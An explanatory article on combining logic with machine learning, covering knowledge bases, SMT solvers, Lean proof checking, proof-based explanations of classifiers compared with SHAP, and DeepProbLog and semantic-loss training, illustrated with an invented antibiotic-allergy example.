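# Using logic and explicit knowledge to explain, check and govern machine-learning systems

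## What logical models and learned models do, and where they can be joined

A machine-learning system learns its behavior from examples. Engineers choose a form of model and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. No one writes down why a particular input should lead to a particular output. To build a logical model, people instead state what they know about a domain as sentences in a formal language, and a program derives what follows. Most AI today is learned, and researchers use logic to explain its decisions, check its answers and stop some of its actions. Systems that combine a neural network with explicit symbolic reasoning are usually called *neurosymbolic*.

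Many tasks can be done with either a logical model or a learned one. *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (Amel, 2019) gives the example of career guidance, where a program can match candidates to occupations using experts' rules or a model trained on past cases. (Kay R. Amel is the pen name of a working group at the French research organization CNRS.) A medical prescription shows the difference more clearly because it involves a prohibition.

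### One prescription, decided twice

Suppose that software has to say whether a patient with a throat infection should get amoxicillin, an antibiotic of the penicillin family. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2024), in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, mention a case of this kind, in which a patient goes without an effective drug because of an allergy to the drug's class. The knowledge needed is short:

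1. Amoxicillin is a penicillin.
2. Anna is allergic to penicillins.
3. If a patient is allergic to a class of drugs, and a drug belongs to that class, the patient must not receive the drug.

These sentences form a knowledge base once they are written in a formal language. A knowledge base is a set of sentences that state what is true, obligatory or permitted in some domain. The first two sentences here are facts and the third is a norm. Together they entail that Anna must not receive amoxicillin, which means that this conclusion is true in every situation where all three are true. Logicians write this as Γ ⊨ α, where Γ is the knowledge base and α is the conclusion.

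Entailment is a relation between meanings, and a computer cannot inspect every possible situation, so it needs a procedure that works on the sentences themselves. The notation Γ ⊢ α means that the procedure derives α from Γ. A procedure is sound if it derives only what the knowledge base entails, and complete if it can derive everything the knowledge base entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) ranks soundness higher, since an unsound program can produce false conclusions from true information. The ranking is less obvious for a safety check, because an incomplete program might miss a prohibition that the check was meant to catch, such as the one on Anna's prescription.

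One widely used procedure, resolution, uses a single rule: infer "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q, or r". It proves a conclusion by assuming it is false and looking for a contradiction.

4. Assume that Anna may receive amoxicillin.
5. From 3 and 4: for any class of drugs, either Anna is not allergic to it or amoxicillin does not belong to it.
6. From 2 and 5: amoxicillin is not a penicillin.
7. Line 6 contradicts line 1, so the assumption is false.

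Each line lists the lines it came from, so a doctor who doubts the answer can trace it back to three premises and dispute one of them. If the allergy entry is a clerical error, someone can remove the prohibition by deleting sentence 2, without changing the reasoning program. Delgrande and colleagues count this separation of knowledge from procedure among the main attractions of the approach.

Missing information is harder to handle. If Carla's file mentions no allergy, classical logic does not permit the conclusion that she has none, because she may have an allergy that nobody recorded. Many systems therefore treat a basic fact as false unless it follows from the knowledge base, which a 2023 preprint by Delgrande and colleagues describes as the closed world assumption. Conclusions drawn this way are provisional because a new entry in Carla's file can overturn them, whereas in classical logic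 adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Rules that hold by default but allow exceptions are called defeasible rules, and they are common in law and ethics.

Now the learned version. A hospital has thousands of past cases, each a row of yes-or-no entries with a note of whether the doctor prescribed amoxicillin. Training a simple classifier on them might produce this formula (the numbers are invented):

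score = −1 + 3 × (positive test) + 1 × (fever) + 1.5 × (an earlier course worked) − 4 × (recorded allergy)

The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, and the software recommends the drug when the probability exceeds one half. Anna has a positive test and an allergy, but no fever and no earlier course. Her score is −2 and her probability about 12 percent, so the classifier agrees with the rules. Ben also has a positive test and an allergy, but he has a fever, and amoxicillin helped him once before. His score is 0.5 and his probability 62 percent, so the classifier recommends a drug that the rules forbid. This happens because a weighted sum treats the allergy as one consideration among several, and the four points it subtracts are not enough to offset the rest.

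A reader can at least see how this happened when the model has four weights. A large neural network has far too many weights for a reader to do this, and its intermediate quantities may not correspond to anything a doctor would recognize.

### Solvers and proof checkers

In practice, two kinds of program carry out most logical reasoning. A solver decides whether some assignment of values satisfies a set of constraints. The basic version, a SAT solver, handles statements that are either true or false. An SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories") also handles numbers and other structured data. Suppose a hospital caps the daily dose of a drug at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and a prescription gives 1,000 milligrams a day to a child who weighs 18 kilograms. The cap for this child is 900 milligrams, so an SMT solver reports that the constraints cannot all hold.

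The same solver can test whether a knowledge base entails a conclusion. The user gives it the knowledge base and the negation of the conclusion. If no assignment satisfies both, the conclusion follows. If an assignment does, the solver returns it as a counterexample, a situation in which everything in the knowledge base is true and the conclusion is false.

A proof checker takes a proof found by other means and accepts it if every step follows by fixed rules. The most important one in what follows is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare it with cryptography, where one party provides a certificate and another verifies it. A person, an automated routine or an AI system can search for the proof by any method, and a small program called the kernel checks the result, so users have to trust the kernel but not the searcher.

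Two soundness bugs that came to light in July 2026 weakened that trust. The release notes of Lean (2026) for July 22 describe the first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running alongside the kernel make it accept any statement as a theorem. According to the notes, such a program already had more direct ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, excerpted on the blog skybrian-links, explains that the kernel accepted this incorrect proof because it exploited another bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a small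 proof of a contradiction, and the bug was fixed an hour after he reported it.

The project's main protection is redundancy. A June presentation, Lean (2026), lists separate kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. The reasoning is that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that one kernel alone would miss. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents the kernel written in Lean, reports that verifying it had already revealed one soundness bug. A checked proof is therefore very strong evidence, though not certainty, and the evidence is stronger when several kernels agree.

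### What each approach costs

People have to write down the knowledge that a logical model uses. Three sentences were enough to decide Anna's case, but a usable prescribing system needs drug classes, interactions, doses and many exceptions, such as the patient whose recorded allergy a later test ruled out. Delgrande and colleagues call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck and acknowledge that researchers were already discussing it in 1998. Community projects such as Wikidata have built very large collections of facts, but typically in languages that can't express complicated rules. Everyday knowledge is even harder to write down, because each exception to a general rule may be rare, but there are so many that one is likely to turn up. Research has not produced a broad system for commonsense reasoning.

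Logical models are also limited by computation. In 1936 Church and Turing showed that no program can decide, for every set of assumptions and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The tutorial for the SMT solver cvc5 presents such solvers as a response to that result, aimed at special cases that are decidable and at methods that work well in practice. Even a small problem can take many steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a proof from three premises that takes 21 lines if the program combines sentences blindly and eight if it follows a sensible strategy, and research problems can need hundreds of thousands of steps. To get answers in reasonable time, designers restrict what the language can express, for instance to simple if-then rules with a single conclusion. Solvers do better in practice than the theoretical results suggest. Amel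 reported in 2019 that SAT solvers could handle problems with hundreds of thousands of variables and millions of constraints in a few minutes, although the worst cases remain out of reach.

The third drawback matters most for joining logic to learning. Sentence 2 was supplied already written, but a real file might contain a scribbled "rash after antibiotics, 2011?", and a program can't work out from the three sentences whether that counts as an allergy to penicillins. The link between a symbol and the raw inputs it stands for is called its grounding, and a rule does not provide the grounding for its symbols. Learned models are good at this kind of recognition.

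Learned models do not come with a stated reason or a guarantee for their answers. Amel observes that even the model that best fits the examples may not be the true one, since the fit depends on which examples happened to be collected. Learning theory can estimate how many examples are enough to make the learned model very likely to come close to the target, and that number grows with the variety of models considered. This is useful, but it only describes how often the model will be right, so it would not have helped Ben.

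### The Dagstuhl case for a partnership

In July 2022, 25 researchers in knowledge representation met for five days at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, to assess the state of their field. Their manifesto, circulated in 2023 and published in December 2024, is the text by Delgrande and colleagues already cited. Its tone was uneasy because knowledge representation had made steady progress while machine learning attracted the publicity, the students and many of the academic posts. In a questionnaire, participants rated combining knowledge with learning as very important, and the workshop report by Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues records the view that progress on this was crucial for the field to stay relevant.

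The argument was that logic and machine learning could help each other. Logic could help learning because rules generalize predictably, while neural networks often failed to generalize systematically, and because rules can substitute for training labels when labels are scarce. Logic could also explain trained models and verify their properties, such as resistance to inputs designed to fool them. Francesca Toni of Imperial College London, who gave the workshop's talk on machine learning, stressed verification and explanation as ways to detect biases and artifacts that a model has learned. Learning could ease the acquisition bottleneck by extracting knowledge from text, and could guide reasoning programs toward the promising parts of a search.

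The manifesto was advocacy by people with a stake in the outcome, and it overreached when it claimed that the emerging limitations of machine learning "can only be overcome with advances in KR". It left open the larger question of whether any general intelligence needs explicit symbols. It also acknowledged weak points. Formal proofs can be too long for non-specialists to follow. Knowledge extracted by learning is noisy, while logical methods expect precise terms. And if researchers could build a rule-based interpreter accurate enough to explain a learned model, they might as well use the interpreter and discard the model. This last objection is strongest against explanations that come from a simplified stand-in, and much weaker against methods that translate the trained model itself into logic.

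Logical and learned models had been partly joined by 2026. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes symbolic methods as already central to developing frontier models, which use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers as tools and as sources of training signals.

### Four places to attach logic

Ben's prescription can be used to compare the options. Designers can add the rule during training by penalizing the classifier whenever it gives an allergic patient a high probability of receiving the drug. Training might then change the allergy weight from −4 to −5, which would lower Ben's score to −0.5. The finished classifier runs as fast as before. But training can still leave some violations in place if that improves accuracy elsewhere, and Marra and colleagues point out that a penalty guarantees nothing about future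 inputs. A more thorough variant places the rules between the network and the training label, so that training uses mistakes in the final answer to correct how the network reads the symbols. The main example below is DeepProbLog, a system that learns to recognize handwritten digits when given only their sums.

Logic can be applied to a classifier's output without changing the classifier. The program looks up sentence 3, finds Ben's allergy and blocks the prescription, however high the score. When the output is an agent's proposed action, such a component is called a shield. The rule is enforced each time the system runs, but only relative to the formal specification and what the system perceives. If Ben's allergy was never recorded in his file, the check allows the prescription. Enforcement can also require more computation than a training penalty, which can use rough approximations. Most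 of the later cases use this approach, including the Pac-Man agent under ethical norms, the checks against tax law and written policies, and the blocking of software agents' actions. The search for scientific laws applies a related test to formulas, which have to fit a background theory as well as the data.

Explaining a classifier's answer afterwards changes neither the model nor the answer. We translate the trained classifier into constraints and use a solver to find which of Anna's details were enough to force the refusal. Her allergy alone was not enough, as Ben's case shows. Her allergy and lack of fever together were enough, because the highest possible score with both is −0.5. A doctor learns from this that an allergy alone does not decide the classifier's answer, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on it. The first case, "Explaining a classifier by proof", develops this method.

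Finally, the learned system can call logic as a tool. A language model could read Anna's notes, write out the three sentences and send them to a solver. The derivation is then open to inspection, but the model still translates the notes into sentences, and if it misreads an allergy, the solver will draw valid conclusions from a false premise. Mathematics suits this approach better because the problem can be stated formally from the start. AlphaProof, which Marra and colleagues cite as a prominent example, pairs a neural network that proposes steps with a formal checker that accepts or rejects them.

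## Explaining a classifier's decision by proof instead of by feature scores

Two entries in Anna's record, her allergy and the absence of fever, were enough to guarantee that the prescription classifier would reject amoxicillin. Researchers call such a set of features, or classifier inputs, an *abductive explanation*. Holding these features at their actual values guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. The set is also minimal, meaning that the guarantee fails if any one of its features is free to vary.

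Most people who explain classifiers use a tool that scores each feature's importance. The best-known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. João Marques-Silva of the University of Lleida in Spain and his colleagues have argued since 2023 that SHAP's scores can mislead, and that scores built on proofs should replace them. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) sets out the whole case. Its counterexamples are valid, but its experiments don't fully support its claims.

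### What is enough, and what could change the answer

Write π(x) for the classifier's answer on an input x, v for the actual input (Anna's record), and 𝔽 for the set of all possible inputs. A set X of features is sufficient if

for every x in 𝔽: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then π(x) = π(v).

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. Anna has two: the allergy with the absence of fever, and the allergy with the absence of a successful earlier course, which keeps her score at −1 or below. Her positive test appears in neither because a positive test only raises the score, so it can't contribute to a refusal.

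A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set Y of features whose change could alter the answer while everything else stays as it is:

for some x in 𝔽: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and π(x) ≠ π(v).

Anna's allergy is one by itself, since deleting it raises her score from −2 to 2. Fever and a successful earlier course form another, because either alone leaves her score below zero, but together they raise it to 0.5.

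Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If they shared none, someone could flip the answer by changing the contrastive features while holding the abductive ones fixed, so the abductive set would not guarantee the answer. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that "hit", or share a feature with, every contrastive explanation, and the reverse also holds. For Anna, any hitting set must contain the allergy and at least one of the other two entries, so the minimal hitting sets are her two abductive explanations. Létoffé and colleagues trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. It lets a program compute all the explanations of one type from all those of the other.

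To find an explanation, a program first translates the trained model into constraints. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, do this for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then sentence, such as "if age is at least 30 and income at least 50,000, this tree's output is −1". For neural networks, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use linear inequalities, plus one yes-or-no variable per neuron that records whether the neuron is switched on. The search itself is short:

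1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Release one feature and have the solver look for an input that matches all the features still fixed but gets a different answer.
3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. If one exists, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

Suppose the program tries to free Anna's entries in the order test, earlier course, fever, allergy. With the test free, her score can't rise above −2. With the earlier course also free, it can't rise above −0.5. When the program frees the fever entry as well, the solver finds a counterexample, Ben's record. The fever entry therefore stays fixed, and so does the allergy entry. If the program tries fever before the earlier course, it ends with the other explanation. One pass is enough because freeing more features can only add counterexamples, so a feature that had to stay fixed can't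 be freed later.

The guarantee covers the classifier's answer but not its confidence. The classifier gives Anna a 12 percent probability of getting the drug, but it could give 38 percent to a patient who shares only her allergy and lack of fever. Chagas and colleagues let the user set a limit on this probability, and their program drops a feature from the explanation only if the worst case stays within the limit. With a limit of 30 percent, the allergy and the missing earlier course would be enough, because their worst case is 27 percent, but the allergy and lack of fever would not. In their tests on boosted trees, ordinary abductive explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the classifier had in the case being explained, and the stricter explanations were only modestly longer.

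### A tree in which the deciding feature scores zero

SHAP takes its scores from a 1953 result of the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Imagine the players joining a group one at a time. Each receives the amount by which the group's value rises when they join, averaged over all possible orders of joining. In SHAP the players are features, and the value of a set S is the model's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest vary:

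v(S) = E[π(x) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S]

The score of feature i among n features is then

score(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two.

Létoffé and colleagues apply this to a small decision tree. Features 1 and 2 are each 0 or 1, and feature 3 is 0, 1 or 2, so there are twelve possible inputs. When feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 0 in four of the six cases. The other two cases both have feature 3 not equal to 2, and the output is 7 in the one where feature 2 is 1 and 4 in the one where feature 2 is 0. The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), and its output is 1.

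Feature 1 alone guarantees this output. Features 2 and 3 can't change it as long as feature 1 stays at 1, so {1} is the only abductive explanation and also the only contrastive one. Now the averages:

| Features held fixed | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 17/12 | 1 | 5/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The 5/3, for instance, comes from the six inputs in which feature 2 is 1. Their outputs are 1, 1, 1, 7, 0 and 0. The scores follow, with terms equal to zero left out:

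- Feature 1: 1/3 × (1 − 17/12) + 1/6 × (1 − 5/3) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = −5/36 − 4/36 + 3/36 + 6/36 = **0**
- Feature 2: 1/3 × (5/3 − 17/12) = 1/12 ≈ **0.083**
- Feature 3: 1/3 × (1/2 − 17/12) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 5/3) = −11/36 − 7/36 = **−0.5**

SHAP therefore gives a score of zero to feature 1, which alone guarantees the prediction, and nonzero scores to the two features that make no difference to it. Fixing feature 1 sometimes lowers the average output and sometimes raises it, and here the effects cancel exactly. The outputs 7 and 4 cause this, although they occur only where feature 1 is 0. Replacing both with 0 changes the scores to 0.5, 0 and 0, as expected, but leaves the guarantee the same. A model's builder can therefore manipulate SHAP's scores by changing outputs that have no bearing on what guarantees the prediction.

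The deciding feature can also get a SHAP score of zero when a model's outputs are real quantities rather than names for classes. Létoffé and colleagues give several such models, including one with continuous inputs whose output can never change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in input. These examples matter because averaging a class called 7 with a class called 4 is arguably meaningless, so users of SHAP usually apply it to a probability or a numerical score.

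The example shows that a SHAP score of zero is no evidence that a feature was irrelevant to the answer. It doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates. SHAP divides the gap between this output and the average output among the features, and the three scores do add up to that gap, −5/12. Holding feature 3 at 2 does lower the average, from about 1.42 to 0.5. The scores mislead people who read them as a list of what the decision depended on.

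### The replacement score and its rankings

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but set v(S), the value of a set of features S, to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. A feature then gets credit only when adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient, much as political scientists measure a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the tree, feature 1 scores 1 and the others score 0. A feature that belongs to no abductive explanation always scores 0.

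Under this scoring, Anna's allergy gets 2/3, the missing fever and the missing earlier course get 1/6 each, and the positive test gets 0. SHAP applied to her numerical score, with all sixteen possible records equally likely, gives −2 for the allergy, +1.5 for the test, −0.75 for the earlier course and −0.5 for the fever. Both lists are right about Anna, but they rank her entries differently. Létoffé and colleagues would call SHAP's figure for the test misleading, because the test is irrelevant in their sense. But a doctor might well want to know that the test counted strongly in favor of the drug and that the allergy outweighed it.

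In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) built a tool called nuSHAP that estimates the new scores from random orderings of the features, and compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets. They tested 50 cases from each dataset, and 20 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which takes the share of features that two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two and so on to the top five, and halves the weight at each step.

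| Dataset | Features | Type of model | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | decision tree | 0.84 |
| mux6 | 6 | decision tree | 0.70 |
| corral | 6 | logistic regression | 0.53 |
| spambase | 57 | nearest neighbors | 0.41 |
| adult | 14 | logistic regression | 0.37 |
| connect-4 | 42 | nearest neighbors | 0.21 |
| spectf | 44 | nearest neighbors | 0.20 |
| dna | 180 | boosted trees | 0.17 |
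| clean1 | 166 | boosted trees | 0.12 |
| coil2000 | 85 | boosted trees | 0.05 |
| MNIST | 784 | neural network | 0.00 |

Létoffé and colleagues report the same results and conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That is fair for MNIST and coil2000 but wrong for iris and mux6. The choice of ranking also matters, since ordering SHAP's scores by absolute value raises the figure for dna from 0.17 to 0.43.

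The overlap could not have reached 1, although *The Explanation Game* emphasizes that it never does. With these settings, the measure's maximum is about 0.97, or about 0.94 for iris, which has only four features. The highest overlaps reported for iris and mux6 are 0.94 and 0.97, so the two tools apparently agreed completely on the top places in at least some cases.

The low figures also have problems. nuSHAP checked sufficiency against the inputs that SHAP had sampled, not against the models. It counted a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input with a different prediction matched the case on that set. The paper calls the resulting explanations "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". This hardly matters for mux6 and corral, since six yes-or-no features allow only 64 inputs and the samples contained nearly all of them. But MNIST images have 784 pixels and there were only about 2,900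 samples, so a set of pixels can pass just because the samples did not include an image that would show it to be insufficient. A top-five comparison of pixels also counts a neighboring pixel as a complete miss.

The results for corral and mux6 are therefore the most informative, because the check was nearly exhaustive there and SHAP still often ordered the features differently. They confirm that the two definitions can order features differently on ordinary trained models as well as on trees built to show the difference. Whether a given difference is an error in SHAP depends on what the user wanted to know, as with Anna's test.

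### What a proof costs for different models

Abductive explanations are quick to compute for some models. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, note that explaining a linear classifier like the one in Anna's case requires solving one easy optimization problem per feature, so the total time grows only polynomially. A single decision tree is also easy to explain, since the program only has to check that the fixed features rule out every path to a different answer. Random forests and neural networks are hard to explain this way. A network with 48 neurons of the usual on-off type has up to 2⁴⁸ activity patterns, and in the worst case a solver must work through a large part of them.

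Gomes and colleagues try to avoid calling the solver. They give each free feature its full range and each fixed feature its value, then work out the lowest and highest number that every neuron could produce. In their two-input example, freeing the second input leaves the winning class with an output between 1.1 and 1.7 and the losing class with one between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges don't overlap, so the explanation can leave out the second input. When the ranges do overlap, they call the solver, but with tighter limits that make the problem easier to solve.

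The new method cut the average time per explanation from about 19 seconds to 2 on a network with six layers of 12 neurons, trained on 64-pixel images of digits. On MNIST, with six layers of eight neurons, the average fell from about 460 seconds to 126. Both networks are tiny. Solver time on MNIST fell to 0.13 seconds for all 20 images, so nearly all of the remaining 2,513 seconds went on other steps. Gomes and colleagues describe their extra steps as a minimal overhead, but their timings contradict this. On a smaller MNIST network, the new method took 122 seconds, compared with 73 for the old one.

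Larger image networks become manageable if the guarantee is weaker. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, prove only that the answer holds while every pixel outside the explanation stays within a small distance of its actual value, which is close to proving that the network is robust around that image. They also release many pixels from the explanation at once. Releasing two features together can change the answer even when releasing either one alone would not, as with fever and an earlier course for Anna. Before releasing a batch, FAME therefore calculates an upper bound on the harm that the whole batch could do.

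For a convolutional network on MNIST, FAME produced explanations of about 122 pixels in 5.6 seconds, compared with 160 pixels in 57 seconds for VeriX+, the best earlier method. For a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, FAME's explanations had 322 pixels and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels and 185 seconds for VeriX+. FAME's explanations were larger for one of the four networks, at 333 pixels against 313, although Boumazouza and colleagues claim they are consistently smaller. They also report a first result for a small ResNet, a deeper type of network common in image recognition.

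Boosted trees fall in between. Explaining them by proof is hard in theory, but they consist of if-then paths that translate directly into logic, and people use them on tables with named columns. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (2026) applies this translation to a boosted-tree model that predicts sudden death in patients with a parasitic heart disease. nuSHAP took 1.7 to 4.5 seconds per case on boosted trees with 85 to 180 features, but it only checked samples.

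### Impossible patients, long explanations and meaningless pixels

The words "whatever the other features do" cover combinations that never occur. Suppose that the hospital's software forbids recording a successful earlier course of penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy, and that Ben's record is a clerical error. Then Anna's allergy fails to be a sufficient explanation by itself only because of a patient who can't exist. If we add the software's rule to the constraints, the highest score for an allergic patient becomes −1, and the allergy alone guarantees the refusal. This works well for rules that somebody can state, but people must again write knowledge down, and a false rule would make the guarantee false for exactly the patients it leaves out. SHAP has a similar weakness, because its averages can also include impossible combinations.

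Length is a harder problem. Nobody can take in a list of 322 pixels, and minimality doesn't help much, since it means only that no feature in the list is superfluous. A much shorter explanation may still exist. A contrastive explanation is sometimes better. Anna's shortest one has a single entry, while both of her abductive explanations have two. For data with fewer features, an explanation can also be too specific, such as "height 180 cm and age 56", which applies to almost nobody else. Rocha Filho and colleagues widen such values into ranges, for instance 175 to 185 cm and 50 to 60 years, without losing the guarantee. Widening one range fully may leave no room to widen the others, so their better method first widens every range partway and then widens each as far as it can. It covered up to 72.6 percent more cases than widening each range fully in turn, but took 55.65 percent more time.

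Even a short explanation is useless if people can't interpret its features. For example, a proof that pixels 212 and 340 guarantee the label "7" doesn't help a reader understand the label. Explanation by proof makes most sense when the inputs are meaningful to people, such as allergies or incomes. Concept bottleneck models can supply such inputs for images because they first predict named concepts and then use those concepts to decide. The proof then starts from the predicted concepts, so it doesn't show whether the network recognized them correctly.

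### Why people keep using SHAP

In a 2025 paper that Létoffé and colleagues quote, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik defend SHAP by its record. They acknowledge that studies have found limitations, but argue that SHAP has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals and that the original paper had more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". They are right on that point, since a successful discovery may have depended on the experiment that followed and not on the score that suggested it. But they also say that the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP need reassessment, and they don't show that any particular published conclusion was wrong.

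A better argument for SHAP is its speed. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of software that detects intrusions into networks of connected devices, found that the version of SHAP made for tree models took about 0.3 milliseconds per case on boosted trees and 140 milliseconds on a random forest. Solver-based explanations of neural networks take seconds or minutes, and those times are only for small networks. SHAP also runs on any model, and it shows whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down, which the corrected scores don't show.

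Some researchers suggest having experts in the field check SHAP's output. Létoffé and colleagues consider this error-prone for complex models, and they have a point, because an expert who already knew which features the model relied on wouldn't need the tool. Their own case against Shapley values has had a mixed reception. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) say that NeurIPS, which had published SHAP, did not accept their paper, and they encourage readers to look at the public reviews. Later versions of the argument appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 and at the AAAI conference in 2025.

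SHAP and a solver can be used together on a model like the hospital's. SHAP can immediately show whether each entry raised or lowered the model's output, and the solver can check any entry with a score near zero before a doctor concludes that it made no difference.

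## Training a network through logical rules: digit sums and driving decisions

A solver can explain a classifier after it has been trained, but logic can also be used during training. This helps when people can easily label a final answer but not the steps that lead to it. The standard example is DeepProbLog's digit task, in which a network learns from pairs of digit images, and each pair is labelled only with the sum of the two digits.

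*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) presented this task along with a programming language for solving it. A DeepProbLog program combines if-then rules with *neural predicates*, which are statements whose probabilities come from a neural network. The digit program has one neural predicate, which gives the probability that an image shows each digit from 0 to 9. Its one rule is that two images add up to Z if the first shows X, the second shows Y, and Z = X + Y. Training can't change the rule, so it can improve the predicted sums only by changing how the network reads the images.

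### From a sum to a digit

Suppose that a half-trained network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.2 of being a 1. For the second image, it gives 0.3 to 0 and 0.7 to 1. The correct sum is 1, and two pairs of digits produce it:

- 0 and 1, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- 1 and 0, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The two pairs can't both be right, so the program adds their probabilities and gets 0.62 as the probability of the correct sum. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.48. It would be zero if the correct sum had a probability of 1.

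The pair in which the first image is a 0 and the second is a 1 contributes 0.56 of the 0.62. Once we know that the sum is 1, the probability that the first image is a 0 rises from 0.8 to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, and the probability that the second image is a 1 rises from 0.7 to the same value. Training moves the network toward these new probabilities. With the usual output layer, the push on each digit's score is the new probability minus the old one, so the first image's score for 0 gets an upward push of about 0.10.

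Some sums are more informative than others. Only two 0s add up to 0 and only two 9s add up to 18, so these sums identify both digits. Once the network can recognize a 0, it can use a sum of 1 to identify the other digit as a 1.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared the program with an ordinary image network that had to assign each pair of images to one of the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and ended with a higher F1 score, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A better baseline, which processed the two images separately with the same layers, narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) attributes the advantage to the ordinary network having to learn 100 combinations of digits, while the neural predicate has to learn only ten digits.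 With 30,000 training pairs, the difference was "significant, but not immense".

The rules also let the trained network do new tasks. After training on single digits, DeepProbLog could add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program, though somewhat less accurately because errors in reading the digits accumulate. In another test, Manhaeve and colleagues wrote a sorting program that did not specify when to swap two numbers, and a network learned this from examples. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the completed program sorted lists of 64 without error. An earlier system of the same kind, trained on lists of four, reached about 21 percent accuracy on lists of 64.

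### A penalty in training or a rule at use

Rules can also enter training as a penalty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the penalty for a rule α and a network's output probabilities p as

L(α, p) ∝ −log Σ [ Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ) ]

The sum runs over every way of setting the outputs to true or false that satisfies the rule. In each term, the first product covers the true outputs and the second covers the false ones. The expression inside the logarithm is therefore the probability that the rule holds if we draw each output independently.

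The classifier recommended amoxicillin for Ben with a probability of 0.62, although his allergy rules it out. The probability of satisfying the rule is therefore 0.38, and the semantic loss is 0.97. Changing the allergy weight from −4 to −5 raises that probability to 0.62 and lowers the semantic loss to 0.47. Training adds the semantic loss, multiplied by a factor that the engineers choose, to the ordinary loss.

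Two formulas with the same meaning always have the same semantic loss. Fuzzy logic, an alternative that turns "and" and "or" into arithmetic on degrees of truth, does not guarantee this. When Xu and colleagues tried a fuzzy version of the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class, one way of writing the rule gave a constant value, so a network could not learn from it.

The semantic loss for that rule let the network learn from unlabeled images, because it pushes the network to commit to one class for each image. With only 100 labeled digits, accuracy rose from 78.5 to 98.4 percent. Xu and colleagues also tried two harder rules. One required the output to form a path when the network predicted the shortest path through a four-by-four grid. The other required the output to be a valid ranking when the network predicted how a person would rank four kinds of sushi.

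| Task | Training | Output obeys the rule | Whole output correct | Individual entries correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | ordinary | 7.0% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| Grid path | with semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 83.1% |
| Sushi ranking | ordinary | 2.7% | 1.0% | 75.8% |
| Sushi ranking | with semantic loss | 55.3% | 13.6% | 72.4% |

The improvement is large, but about 30 percent of the predicted paths were still invalid. The penalty applies only during training, so nothing stops the trained network from breaking the rule. DeepProbLog applies its rule to every prediction and gives zero probability to any sum that contradicts the digits. This guarantee covers only the addition, so the sum can still be wrong if the network misreads the digits.

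### What the probabilities cost to compute

Both methods need the total probability of all the assignments that satisfy a formula. Computing this total is called *weighted model counting*, because logicians call a satisfying assignment a model and each model is weighted by its probability.

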